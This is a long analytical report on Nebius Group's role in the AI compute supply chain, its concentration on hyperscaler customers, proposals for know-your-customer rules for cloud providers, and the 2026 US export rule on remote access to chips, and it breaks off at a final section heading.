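# Nebius Group in the AI compute supply chain and in compute governance

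## What Nebius does and who gets its computing power

Nebius Group N.V. is an Amsterdam-based company that runs large clusters of AI chips and rents them to other companies. Until 2024 it was Yandex N.V., the Dutch parent of the Russian technology group Yandex, which began as a search engine in 1997. Its shares had traded on Nasdaq since 2011, but the exchange suspended trading in them in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. In July 2024 the company sold all its Russian assets to a consortium of Russian investors and kept several businesses outside Russia. It renamed itself Nebius Group that August and returned to Nasdaq in October, with Arkady Volozh as chief executive and more than 1,000 former Yandex employees. It still owns a self-driving vehicle company and an online school, but AI computing brought in about 98% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Letter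 to shareholders Q2 2026* (2026).

### From chip to customer

AI developers need computing power to train models and to run them. Training adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) over many passes through data. Running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question, is called inference. Both mostly use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. Developers can buy GPUs or rent them. Renting computing capacity over a network is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

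Hyperscalers, very large technology companies that run data centers worldwide, dominate this trade. Examples include Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, though Meta builds mainly for its own use. Nebius belongs to a younger group, the independent GPU clouds or "neoclouds", whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave, an American company in the same group, is larger than Nebius.

Nebius is due to supply Meta with a cluster of Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's new generation, from early 2027. Nvidia designs the chips, and a foundry, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, makes them. Server manufacturers then mount the chips in racks with memory, cooling and networking; the version that Nebius is testing links 72 GPUs in one rack. Nebius enters the supply chain around this point. Morningstar's *Nebius Group NV*, a company profile for investors, credits Nebius with designing its own servers and data centers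 as well as operating them. By August 2026 Nebius had received its first Vera Rubin systems and was testing computing, networking and scheduling software together as one system.

The racks need a building and a lot of electricity. Nebius builds some data centers itself. Elsewhere it uses colocation, which means renting space and power in another company's data center for its own hardware. Since mid-2026 it has also offered its software and designs to partners who own the hardware. Nebius has an agreement with Bloom Energy for fuel cells that generate power on site.

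Nebius's cloud software runs on top of the hardware and lets customers start jobs, store data and control who has access. Another service, Token Factory, runs open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. Its customers don't need to manage any chips. The customer at the end of the supply chain may be a hyperscaler, an AI lab or a drug discovery startup.

Nebius covers the middle of the supply chain, from server design to cloud software, and depends on others at both ends. This position matters for compute governance, which means overseeing AI by tracking, allocating or restricting the chips and data centers it needs. Chips are physical and come from few makers, and cloud providers choose which customers can use them. A government could try to influence AI development through that choice.

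### How big it is

Nebius's third-quarter results, published on November 12, 2026, show revenue of $980.8 million, up from $146.1 million a year earlier, and a net loss of $37.5 million, down from $119.6 million. The company expects capital spending of about $27 billion in 2026, above its earlier forecast of $20–25 billion, and $40–45 billion in 2027. These figures come from *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026), an account of the results by the Russian trade site ServerNews. Nebius expects 2026 revenue at the bottom of its $3.0–3.4 billion range, so its forecast capital spending for the year is about nine times its expected revenue.

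Data center companies also measure their size by electrical power. Contracted power is what a company has secured through agreements for land and electricity, and connected power is the part that has reached its data centers. Nebius reported 4 gigawatts of contracted power in November 2026 and aims for 5 by the end of the year. A year earlier, it had set a target of 800 megawatts to 1 gigawatt of connected power by the end of 2026, so most of the contracted power is for future capacity.

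Nebius has delayed some of that capacity, moving several colocation projects, including later stages of its New Jersey site, into the first half of 2027. Management says the related customer contracts remain in force. The delays seem to affect the revenue forecast. Revenue for the first nine months was $1.96 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3*, so the bottom of the annual forecast range implies about $1.04 billion for the last quarter. That would be only 6% more than in the third quarter, when revenue grew 68% from the previous quarter.

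### What smaller buyers can get

The argument that independent GPU clouds widen access is that they give young AI labs an alternative to renting from Microsoft, Google or Amazon, which sell AI models of their own and need chips for them. Nebius sells no frontier model. It has a strong commercial reason to want many labs as customers, and it can offer them thousands of chips without the labs having to build anything.

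In the second quarter of 2026, Nebius signed four contracts worth more than $1 billion each on average. One was with Reflection, which will train and run open-weight models on Nebius's chips, and another was with Cohere, which builds AI systems for businesses. The third was with a US lab that Nebius does not name, for "frontier model development", and the fourth was with a quantitative trading firm. Smaller customers include AMI, a research company that Yann LeCun co-founded, and Prima Mente, which used a dedicated cluster to scale a model of Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease from 1 billion to 68 billion parameters.

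Nebius does not give chip counts for these customers, but the contract terms allow a rough estimate of cluster size. The four large deals bring in $20–25 million a year per megawatt, and Nebius's core contracts run for one to three years. On those terms, a $1 billion contract buys between about 13 megawatts (three years at the higher price) and 50 megawatts (one year at the lower price). That is a large cluster, but a small fraction of the gigawatt that Nebius hoped to have connected by the end of 2026.

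One training run can be sized more directly. Basecamp Research trained a biological model with 28 billion parameters on 9.7 trillion tokens, the units into which a model's data is divided, entirely on Nebius. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (28 × 10⁹) × (9.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations

This is a lot of computing for a biology startup, but it is well short of frontier-scale compute, meaning enough connected chips to train or widely serve models near the most capable of their time. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, about six times this amount. The largest developers passed that level years ago.

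Developers who only want to run models can more easily do so through Token Factory, which offers open-weight models such as Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Its inference work more than tripled in the second quarter. Nebius has also opened an early version of a program that gives developers free credits. Inference is a fairly new direction for Nebius. Customers had mainly come to it for training, according to LeMagIT's *Data centers, entraînement, inférence, agents IA* (2026), a French trade report on the company's plans.

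The access argument is weakest on price and terms. Nebius now sells the three- to six-month contracts that a startup might need, but it puts their price at $40–50 million per megawatt per year, about twice the rate for longer deals. Older chips cost over 30% more in the second quarter than in the first. Nebius's first auction of capacity brought its highest price yet for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. About 70% of the quarter's deals included prepayment, which Nebius describes as the market standard. Visible Alpha (2026), a financial data firm, attributes Nebius's bargaining power to an industry-wide shortage of AI data centers.

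The trend since then favors buyers with cash. On qualifying contracts from the third quarter, prepayments covered more than 100% of the related capital spending, up from 50–60% in the quarter before, so those customers paid for the machines before they could use them. A university group, unlike a lab that has just raised a billion dollars, almost certainly cannot do that, so the credits and Token Factory matter more to it than the large clusters do.

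### Who holds the contracts

Critics of the access argument can cite three contracts under which Nebius supplies computing power to Microsoft and Meta. Microsoft signed the first in September 2025, for $17.4–19.4 billion. In November 2025, Nebius (2025) announced a five-year agreement with Meta worth about $3 billion. A second agreement with Meta followed in March 2026, worth up to $27 billion over five years.

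Of that $27 billion, Meta has firmly committed to buying $12 billion of dedicated capacity. The other $15 billion is for capacity in clusters that Nebius is building for its ordinary cloud customers. Nebius may offer this capacity to others first, and Meta will buy what remains. Nebius says in its announcement that it "currently intends to sell this capacity to third-party customers", and Reuters' *Nebius signs AI infrastructure deals with Meta worth up to $27 billion* (2026) describes the same terms.

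Meta is thus a buyer of last resort. This helps Nebius, which can build without fear of empty data centers. It could help smaller customers too, since the clusters might not exist without the guarantee. But "currently intends" is only a statement of plans, and Meta's commitment also gives Nebius little reason to cut prices to fill the machines.

Microsoft and Meta account for most of Nebius's remaining performance obligations, the value of signed contracts that it has yet to deliver, which stood at about $38.7 billion on September 30, 2026. At the lower Microsoft figure, the two companies' firm contracts total 17.4 + 3 + 12 = $32.4 billion. Nebius had already delivered part of this by September 30, but its revenue from all customers over the preceding twelve months was about $2.2 billion, so the delivered part can be no more than roughly that amount. Between $30.2 billion and $32.4 billion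 of the remaining obligations is therefore owed to Microsoft and Meta.

The $38.7 billion cannot include all of the optional $15 billion, because the Microsoft and Meta contracts would then add up to more than that. The table adds the $15 billion separately.

| The optional $15 billion | Microsoft and Meta | All contracts | Hyperscaler share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | $30.2–32.4bn | $38.7bn | 78–84% |
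| Meta takes all of it | $45.2–47.4bn | $53.7bn | 84–88% |
| Other customers take all of it | $30.2–32.4bn | $53.7bn | 56–60% |

The last row assumes that other customers pay what Meta would have paid, and that no contract already in the total uses these clusters. Using the top of Microsoft's range would add about five percentage points to the first row. Under any of these assumptions, two companies account for more than half of the contracted value.

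The table may overstate their hold on Nebius for two reasons. First, Nebius has signed more than $12 billion of contracts since the start of July, but its remaining obligations rose by only $1.2 billion in the quarter to September, so much of the new business probably came later or falls outside the measure. If all of it came from other customers, the figure in the first row would drop to between 62% and 67%. Nebius has not identified the buyers, and either hyperscaler could be among them.

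The other is contract length, because a five-year contract adds more to a backlog than a one-year contract for the same number of chips. If Microsoft's contract runs for five years, as Meta's do, the firm contracts bring in about $6.5 billion a year, roughly half of the $12–13 billion in revenue that Nebius expects for 2027. The hyperscalers' share of the chips is probably higher than that, because they seem to pay less per chip. Nebius's base for 2026 is about $12 million a year per megawatt, compared with more than $20 million for the deals it signed in the second quarter.

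Volozh, the chief executive, responds that the large contracts fund the rest of the business. When he announced the second Meta agreement, he said that such contracts would "accelerate the build-out and growth of our core AI cloud business". This can work because lenders charge less when a financially strong customer has promised to pay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nebius raised $775 million by borrowing against its GPUs*, reported a loan secured on installed chips and the payments due under one long-term customer contract, at 2.5 percentage points above a benchmark US interest rate. Nebius plans more loans of this kind.

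But the cross-subsidy argument is weaker now than when Nebius was small. So far, the loan equals only about 3% of the capital spending planned for 2026, while Nebius expects $10 billion in customer prepayments this year and $17–20 billion next year. If ordinary cloud customers now prepay the full cost of their machines, Nebius needs the hyperscalers' credit less than it did in 2025.

### Nvidia on both sides

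Nvidia supplies Nebius's GPUs and also owns part of the company. It bought a 0.5% stake as part of a $700 million share sale in December 2024, and on March 11, 2026, five days before the second Meta agreement, it announced that it would invest another $2 billion. Critics of such arrangements say the supplier's money can come straight back to it as chip orders, which makes demand look larger than it is. They also say that such a cloud, though independent of the hyperscalers, still depends on one supplier for scarce new chips.

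The first worry looks minor in this case, because Nvidia's $2 billion would cover only about 7% of Nebius's capital spending for 2026, and customers are prepaying five times as much. The second is harder to dismiss, because Nebius lists dependence on key vendors among its business risks, and early access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin is part of what it sells. Still, Nvidia may favor wider access up to a point. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design their own AI chips, so Nvidia gains from having strong customers outside that group. But it has no similar reason to care whether those customers rent the chips to Microsoft and Meta.

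### New buyers or more capacity for the old ones

The two sides mostly accept the same figures but disagree about what would have happened without Nebius, specifically whether it brings new buyers to the frontier or adds capacity for companies already there.

It is fairly clear that Microsoft and Meta rent from Nebius because they cannot build data centers fast enough, even though both build on a far larger scale than Nebius does. A late-2025 news report carried on LexisNexis describes capacity constraints even at Microsoft and Amazon. Nebius said in a shareholder letter, cited by TechInformed, that its available capacity had limited the size of its first contract with Meta. At about that time, Volozh said that the company had sold out of capacity. Hyperscalers were taking whatever capacity they could get, and smaller customers had to compete with them for it.

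Foundries and chip designers determine how many advanced GPUs are made each year, so most of the GPUs Nebius installs would otherwise have gone to another buyer. Nebius can add to the world's usable computing power by finding electricity and buildings sooner than others would. Otherwise, it affects only who gets to use the chips, and so far most of its contracts by value are with two of the largest buyers in the world.

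The best evidence on the other side is the contracts from the second quarter of 2026. Reflection, Cohere and the unnamed lab are not hyperscalers, and each now has a large block of computing power for at least a year. They might have found it at CoreWeave or a hyperscaler, but capacity is so short that this is far from certain. But the four deals together are worth a little over $4 billion, about an eighth as much as the firm contracts with Microsoft and Meta. Clusters of 13 to 50 megawatts also leave these customers with considerably less computing power than the largest developers.

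Under its present contracts, Nebius mainly adds capacity for existing frontier developers, and it also supports a second tier of well-funded labs. That balance could shift in 2027, when the clusters covered by Meta's $15 billion guarantee are due to start opening. If labs such as Reflection fill them, the hyperscaler share will fall toward 60%, and there will be much stronger evidence that independent GPU clouds widen access.

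## Should cloud providers check who uses their chips?

Cloud providers control who uses their chips, so some researchers propose that governments impose know-your-customer (KYC) rules on them. These rules require a company to verify who its customers are and, in some versions, to report certain uses. Banks already follow such rules to prevent money laundering.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed extending know-your-customer rules to AI. They argued that after a chip leaves the country, a government cannot recall it or control its use, but a provider that rents the chip out knows how much each customer uses and can end access at any time. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, added that each provider typically serves several AI developers, so a regulator could oversee many developers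 through a few providers. Both proposals cover only frontier-scale compute and would not affect ordinary cloud customers.

### The proposed duties

The provider would first verify the customer's identity. For a company, Egan and Heim's list includes proof of incorporation and the names of its directors and beneficial owners (the people who control the company or hold at least 25% of it). The provider would check these details against government registries. It would also ask what the computing is for and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer sublets it to.

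After checking who its customers are, a cloud provider would keep records of how much computing each large customer used and which large requests the provider refused. After an accident or a crime involving an AI model, investigators could use these records to trace the model to its developer.

The third duty is to flag large training runs. Egan and Heim propose a threshold based on the total number of operations, set at the level of the leading models of the day (GPT-4 when they wrote). Warnings would come at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and a customer who reached it without passing the identity checks would lose access.

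Reporting would cover fewer customers than record keeping. The provider would tell the government about customers that fit a "high-risk" profile, such as a company on a US trade blacklist or one with unclear funding. Heim and colleagues would also have the provider report when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

Finally, the provider would cut off a customer when ordered to. Providers already suspend accounts, so this is technically easy, but the legal authority for such orders was missing when Heim and colleagues wrote. No US law explicitly required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later.

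### What a provider can see

A provider knows its customer's name, payment details and internet addresses. It counts chips and hours for billing, and it monitors power draw and network traffic to keep the machines working. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often collect more detailed measurements, such as how busy the chips are. But a provider normally can't see a customer's code or data, so it can't confirm what a job is for.

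A cloud provider can make a good guess about what its customers are running. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, and the chips regularly exchange data with each other but little with the outside. In one line of research that Heim and colleagues review, software distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, and even a 5% error rate could send regulators too many false reports.

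President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ if the model learned mainly from biological sequences. In a case from Nebius, Basecamp Research's biological model used about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the first threshold but 16 times the second. A provider that only counted operations could not tell which threshold applied. Heim and colleagues list detecting biological data without looking at the data itself as a problem that needs more research.

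### One training run, split several ways

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, or about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. Together they deliver 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days

Reaching 10²⁶ takes ten times as long, about 290 days. These figures depend heavily on the assumed speed per chip. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, which implies about half that speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take 540 days. A provider that measures how busy the chips are can narrow the range.

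The provider's count is also an upper limit on the computing used to train any single model. Egan and Heim note that a developer may use two to four times as much computing in total as the final training run. A customer who has used 10²⁵ operations may therefore have trained a model with only 2.5–5 × 10²⁴.

The table shows what happens if the threshold is 10²⁵ and the customer divides the job.

| How the job runs | Chips at each provider | Days at each | Operations each provider counts | Share of threshold |
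|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 10,000 | 29 | 10²⁵ | 100% |
| Two at the same time | 5,000 | 29 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 50% |
| Two in turn | 10,000 | 14.5 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 50% |
| Four at the same time | 2,500 | 29 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25% |

With two providers, each sees the customer reach the first warning level just as the job ends, and with four, none gets a warning.

Splitting the job between two providers still leaves evidence. If they run it in turn, each sees 10,000 chips working fast enough to cross the threshold within a month. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to track computing speed as well as total computation. If they run it at the same time, the sites have to exchange updates throughout, which slows the training and creates unusual traffic leaving the data center.

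### Objections and replies

Bank customers reacted to reporting rules in much the same way, by breaking up transactions to stay under a $10,000 limit. Heim and colleagues reply that AI developers would find it harder to split their work across providers. Each new generation of models needs roughly ten times as much computing as the last, so if the threshold were set just above current models, a developer training a next-generation model would have to use more than ten providers to stay below it.

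This works better for fast training runs than for slow ones. In the example above, a customer could split 10²⁶ operations among 20 providers over 290 days, and each provider would count only 5 × 10²⁴. That takes 500 chips per provider, which many companies can supply. The main obstacle would be the slow connections between the 20 sites, but better methods for training across distant clusters would make them less of a problem.

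Providers could detect a job split between them by comparing customer lists, but US antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing this information. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance on what the law allows, and cryptographic methods that reveal only the names that appear on both lists.

Those methods fail if the customer buys through shell companies with different names. Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule due in January 2024, requiring companies to disclose their owners to the Treasury, would help. The Treasury exempted US-registered companies in March 2025, so the rule now helps much less. Their other reply has held up better. They argued that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team and are few enough for a government unit to investigate each buyer.

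Privacy and trade secrets are a bigger concern for the industry. The i2Coalition, a trade body for internet infrastructure companies, asked in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. This would protect secrets, but it would leave the regulator with little more than the customer's word. Heim and colleagues answer that billing records can show how much computing a customer used. Verifying identity takes more work, because customers can fake many of their details, but it does not require access to their code or data. For more detailed questions, they suggest confidential computing, hardware that could let a customer prove a fact about a job without revealing the code, though nobody had fully tested it for this purpose when they wrote. The privacy objection is therefore strong against inspecting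 workloads but fairly weak against checking identity.

Cost is harder to judge. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. They expected KYC for AI to be much cheaper because it would affect only a few well-resourced providers, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Independent GPU clouds have grown a lot since then, so more companies, including smaller ones, would now have to comply. Heim and colleagues accept that this could strengthen the hyperscalers, and they propose common standards and open-source tools to limit the burden. A company that rents out 10,000 chips to one customer can surely afford a compliance team, but one with 500 chips may not be able to. Exempting small providers, however, would help customers avoid the checks by splitting a job among several of them.

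The largest gap concerns labs that own their chips, because no outside provider can check them. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to in-house computing. They also propose inspections and whistleblower schemes, since a company has little reason to report itself. This part of the plan doesn't rely on cloud providers, so the regulator would have to do most of the checking.

### What the law requires

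The US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a much broader rule on January 29 of that year. It would have made US cloud infrastructure (IaaS) providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little computing they used. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, said the duty would extend to foreign resellers and the government could restrict malicious actors' access.

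Providers would also have had to report foreign customers' training of large models that could help with cyberattacks. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, this duty would have applied when a provider knew of such training or was aware of a "high probability" of it. Deliberately avoiding that knowledge would not have exempted a provider. According to another law firm, Fenwick, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the proposal also included audits, government approval of each provider's identification program, and civil and criminal penalties, and its definition of IaaS was broad enough to cover domain name services, which are unrelated to training AI.

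The proposal drew on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, on identity checks, in January 2021. The second was Biden's AI order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, removing the basis for the duty to report AI training. In March 2025, AGORA's policy database entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, listed the rule as not enacted.

The EU AI Act puts the duties on model developers. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A cloud company that only rents out the chips has no duty under the act to identify the developer or report the training run. Heim and colleagues see a weakness in both the European and the American approach because they relied on developers' own reports and neither came with a practical way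 to verify them, such as spot checks.

### What Nebius asks of its customers

Under its standard terms, Nebius opens an account for anyone over 18 who gives a valid e-mail address and completes an onboarding form. Customers certify that they are not under sanctions and that no sanctioned party owns or controls them. The certification also covers several US export blacklists. Nebius can ask for documents to confirm a customer's details and can suspend a customer who does not provide them within five days. It can also suspend access when a government agency or court orders it to.

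These terms cover much of the first and last proposed duties, but Nebius can choose whether to ask for proof. They don't require every large customer to name its beneficial owners or state the purpose of a training run. Nebius may well ask for more when it negotiates a billion-dollar contract, since it needs to know that the customer can pay.

Monitoring is similarly optional. Nebius' *Acceptable use policy* bans false identity details and gives the company a right, but no obligation, to investigate violations. The policy does not mention large training runs, but it bans cryptocurrency mining and allows technical measures to limit it, so Nebius already reserves the right to restrict one type of workload. After a violation, Nebius may also copy the memory of a customer's virtual machines. Contract and policy are therefore part of what keeps Nebius from seeing a customer's data, at least when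 the customer has not used confidential computing.

### Who would do the checking

Nebius's contracts with Microsoft and Meta make it harder to say who the customer is. In March 2026, New Project Media's *Nebius to pursue full-stack AI cloud expansion leveraging hyperscale data center contracts* reported that roughly half of Nebius's computing capacity went to its very large customers. If Microsoft rents a cluster and lets its own cloud customers use it, Nebius can verify Microsoft's identity, measure the power draw and watch some of the network traffic, but only Microsoft knows who the final user is. Microsoft would therefore have to do the identity checks, and a rule that covered only Nebius's direct customer would accomplish very little.

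If a hyperscaler trains its own models on chips rented from Nebius, then Nebius, an outside company, has its own record of the computing used. That record would not exist if Meta, for example, had trained the model in its own data center. This partly makes up for the lack of an outside check on labs that otherwise check themselves. But Nebius depends on Meta and Microsoft for more than half of its contracted revenue, so it has a strong reason not to report either of them unless the law requires it.

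Since July 2026, Nebius has also invited partners to supply data centers for its platform. The partner pays for and owns the building and the chips, runs the site, and obtains regulatory and export approvals. Nebius installs and maintains the cloud software and sells the capacity to its own customers. Partners can also bring customers to the same platform. Nebius's published division of responsibilities does not assign customer screening to either side.

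Nebius is the natural choice to check the customers it brings, because it signs them up and manages the service they use. A partner probably knows its own customers best, while Nebius's software can measure their computing use. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would need to make one company responsible and require the other to share what it knows. Nebius could cut a customer off through its software, and the partner could do so by shutting down the machines.

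### More gaps or more checkpoints

Opponents of KYC can point out that every independent GPU cloud gives a customer who wants to evade the checks another place to buy part of a training run. These clouds also operate under different laws. Nebius, for example, signs customers through Dutch, Israeli and American companies, and the 2024 US proposal would probably have covered only the American one directly.

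Supporters can answer that independent clouds are outside companies that run some of the largest developers' computing. Shared platforms could also help. Heim and colleagues think one provider can fairly easily detect a job spread across its own data centers, so ten partners on Nebius's platform should be easier to oversee than ten separate clouds.

Which side is right depends largely on the size of the training run. Few providers can host a run that needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips, and each will know its customer by name, so Nebius adds a useful checkpoint for runs of that size. A run near 10²⁵ operations can be split among several companies, with a few thousand chips at each. More providers make evasion easier in that case, unless they all have to verify who owns their customers and can compare customers with each other. While checks remain largely voluntary, a customer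 rejected by one provider can try another.

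## US export controls on rented chips

Nebius is a Dutch company, but it must follow US export law because that law applies to the chips it uses. Nvidia designs its GPUs in the United States, and TSMC uses American software and equipment to make them. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item that a foreign factory makes with certain US technology is subject to US export law even if it never enters the United States. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore require a license to ship a GPU from Taiwan to Finland, or to put it to a new use once it is there.

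For years BIS used this power to control who received advanced chips, but not who used them remotely. A Chinese company needed a license to buy such GPUs for a data center in Malaysia, but could generally rent the same GPUs there without one. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closed much of this gap.

### How renting stayed legal

In January 2009, BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to US export rules. It reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Cloud customers get the results of a calculation without the chip being shipped to them. This distinction became much more important in October 2022, when BIS began restricting shipments of advanced AI chips to China.

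In January 2025, the Biden administration tried a worldwide system that sorted countries into three groups, the AI Diffusion Rule (the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). The United States and 18 allies, including the Netherlands, Finland, France and Germany, faced few limits. Seventeen other EU members, such as Poland, Portugal and Austria, were in a middle group, with a default limit of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s per country through 2027. China and other countries under US arms embargoes made up the last group. A Dutch company such as Nebius could have applied for trusted status, but would have had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the top group and no more than 7% in any single country outside it.

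The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. That month it also warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider could require a license if the supplier knew that the provider would use them to train models for Chinese weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial rental remained legal.

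In January 2026, BIS began reviewing sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. Buyers had to check their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. Guidance in May 2026 dealt with the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Exporters already needed a license to ship advanced chips, to any destination, to a company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, but these subsidiaries could still rent the chips.

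### What needs a license now

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to export or reexport advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the party doing so has "knowledge" that a data center will use them to give a restricted customer a significant volume of computing power. The rule also covers indirect access. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

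A restricted customer is a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and Russia, so Nebius's former Russian business would count as a restricted customer. Because the test is where the customer or its ultimate parent is based, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is restricted even if it rents chips in Finland. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, incorrectly describes the limits as applying to data centers in embargoed countries.

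As in the 2024 proposal for cloud providers, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly likely, and deliberate ignorance is no defense. BIS also expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). The limit applies to a single data center or to several linked ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Linked data centers share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises providers to consider separating computing for restricted customers from the rest.

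The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data center abroad starts serving a restricted customer above the limit, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer needs a license, even if that party was not involved in the original sale. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement.

Data centers that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt. BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments and is accepting them until January 19, 2027, so some details could still change.

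### The threshold in chips

A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, with a multiplication and the addition that follows it counting as two operations. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

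The table repeats the calculation for newer chips, using the speeds that Nvidia publishes without the shortcut of skipping zeros in the data.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000–60,000 | 200–223 |
| Rubin | 140,000–200,000 | 60–86 |

The figure for Rubin is a range because Nvidia gives a higher speed for inference than for training. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, the kind Nebius is testing, totals between 10.1 million and 14.4 million TPP. One rack could therefore require a license, and two certainly would.

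This is far below frontier scale. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 758 H100s would need just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. The limit applies to the chips' speed, not their total work, so a customer with 750 H100s could use them for years without crossing it.

*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rental price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, so renting 200 of them for a year costs about $12.6 million. A provider therefore has to look into many customers much smaller than the labs that sign billion-dollar contracts.

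### One customer, two Nebius data centers

Suppose a company in Singapore with a parent in Shenzhen wants to rent 1,000 H100s from Nebius to train a language model. The company is a restricted customer because its parent is in China, and the chips total 15.8 million TPP.

This needs a license at Nebius's data center in Mäntsälä, Finland. If Nebius has to order new chips for the job, the exporter must get the license once it knows what the chips are for. If the chips are already in Mäntsälä, giving them to this customer is a change of use, and Nebius or another party to the transfer must get the license. These requirements apply even though Finland is a US ally and Nebius is a Dutch company.

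If the customer takes 500 chips in Finland and 500 at another Nebius site in Europe, each half is 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit. Whether Nebius needs a license then depends on whether the sites are linked. Using the same cloud software at both may not link them, but running the training job across both very likely would. With 700 chips in total, the customer would stay below the limit and Nebius would not need a license under this rule.

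The same rental in New Jersey is probably outside the rule. Moving chips between customers there is not an export, nor is it an in-country transfer, which US export law defines as a change of user or use within a foreign country. BIS also describes the new restrictions as covering "overseas data centers", but its explanation of the rule elsewhere refers to data centers "wherever located", which leaves some doubt. The New Jersey chips might count toward the limit if Nebius linked them to a site abroad.

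If New Jersey is indeed exempt, a Chinese-owned company can rent a large cluster there more freely than in Finland. BIS may worry less about chips within reach of American courts and police. But the 2024 proposal to make US cloud providers identify their foreign customers never became law, so the government might not know about such a customer.

### What is known about Nebius's customers

The largest customers Nebius has named, Microsoft, Meta, Reflection and Cohere, are headquartered in the United States or Canada. They account for most of its contracted revenue, so the rule does not directly threaten the core of its business. This is not evidence of where its smaller customers are based. Renting to a Chinese customer would not in itself breach the rule, since rentals below the threshold need no license and larger ones can be licensed.

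Chinese companies developed Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, two of the models on Token Factory. Offering these models does not appear to count as serving those companies, because Nebius runs them for its own customers. Hosting a model on a Chinese developer's behalf would be different.

According to Faisal, Nebius's shares fell 26.7% and CoreWeave's fell 19.9% between November 13 and the end of the month. AI shares were falling generally, so these losses are very weak evidence about either company's customers.

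A separate provision of the rule may affect Nebius more, because it could limit where the company expands. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. Microsoft could therefore receive chips for a data center in Malaysia without the license that Nebius would need. This gives American hyperscalers an advantage over Nebius, which is Dutch, and over the local partners that it hopes will supply data centers for its platform.

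### How much Chinese labs relied on renting

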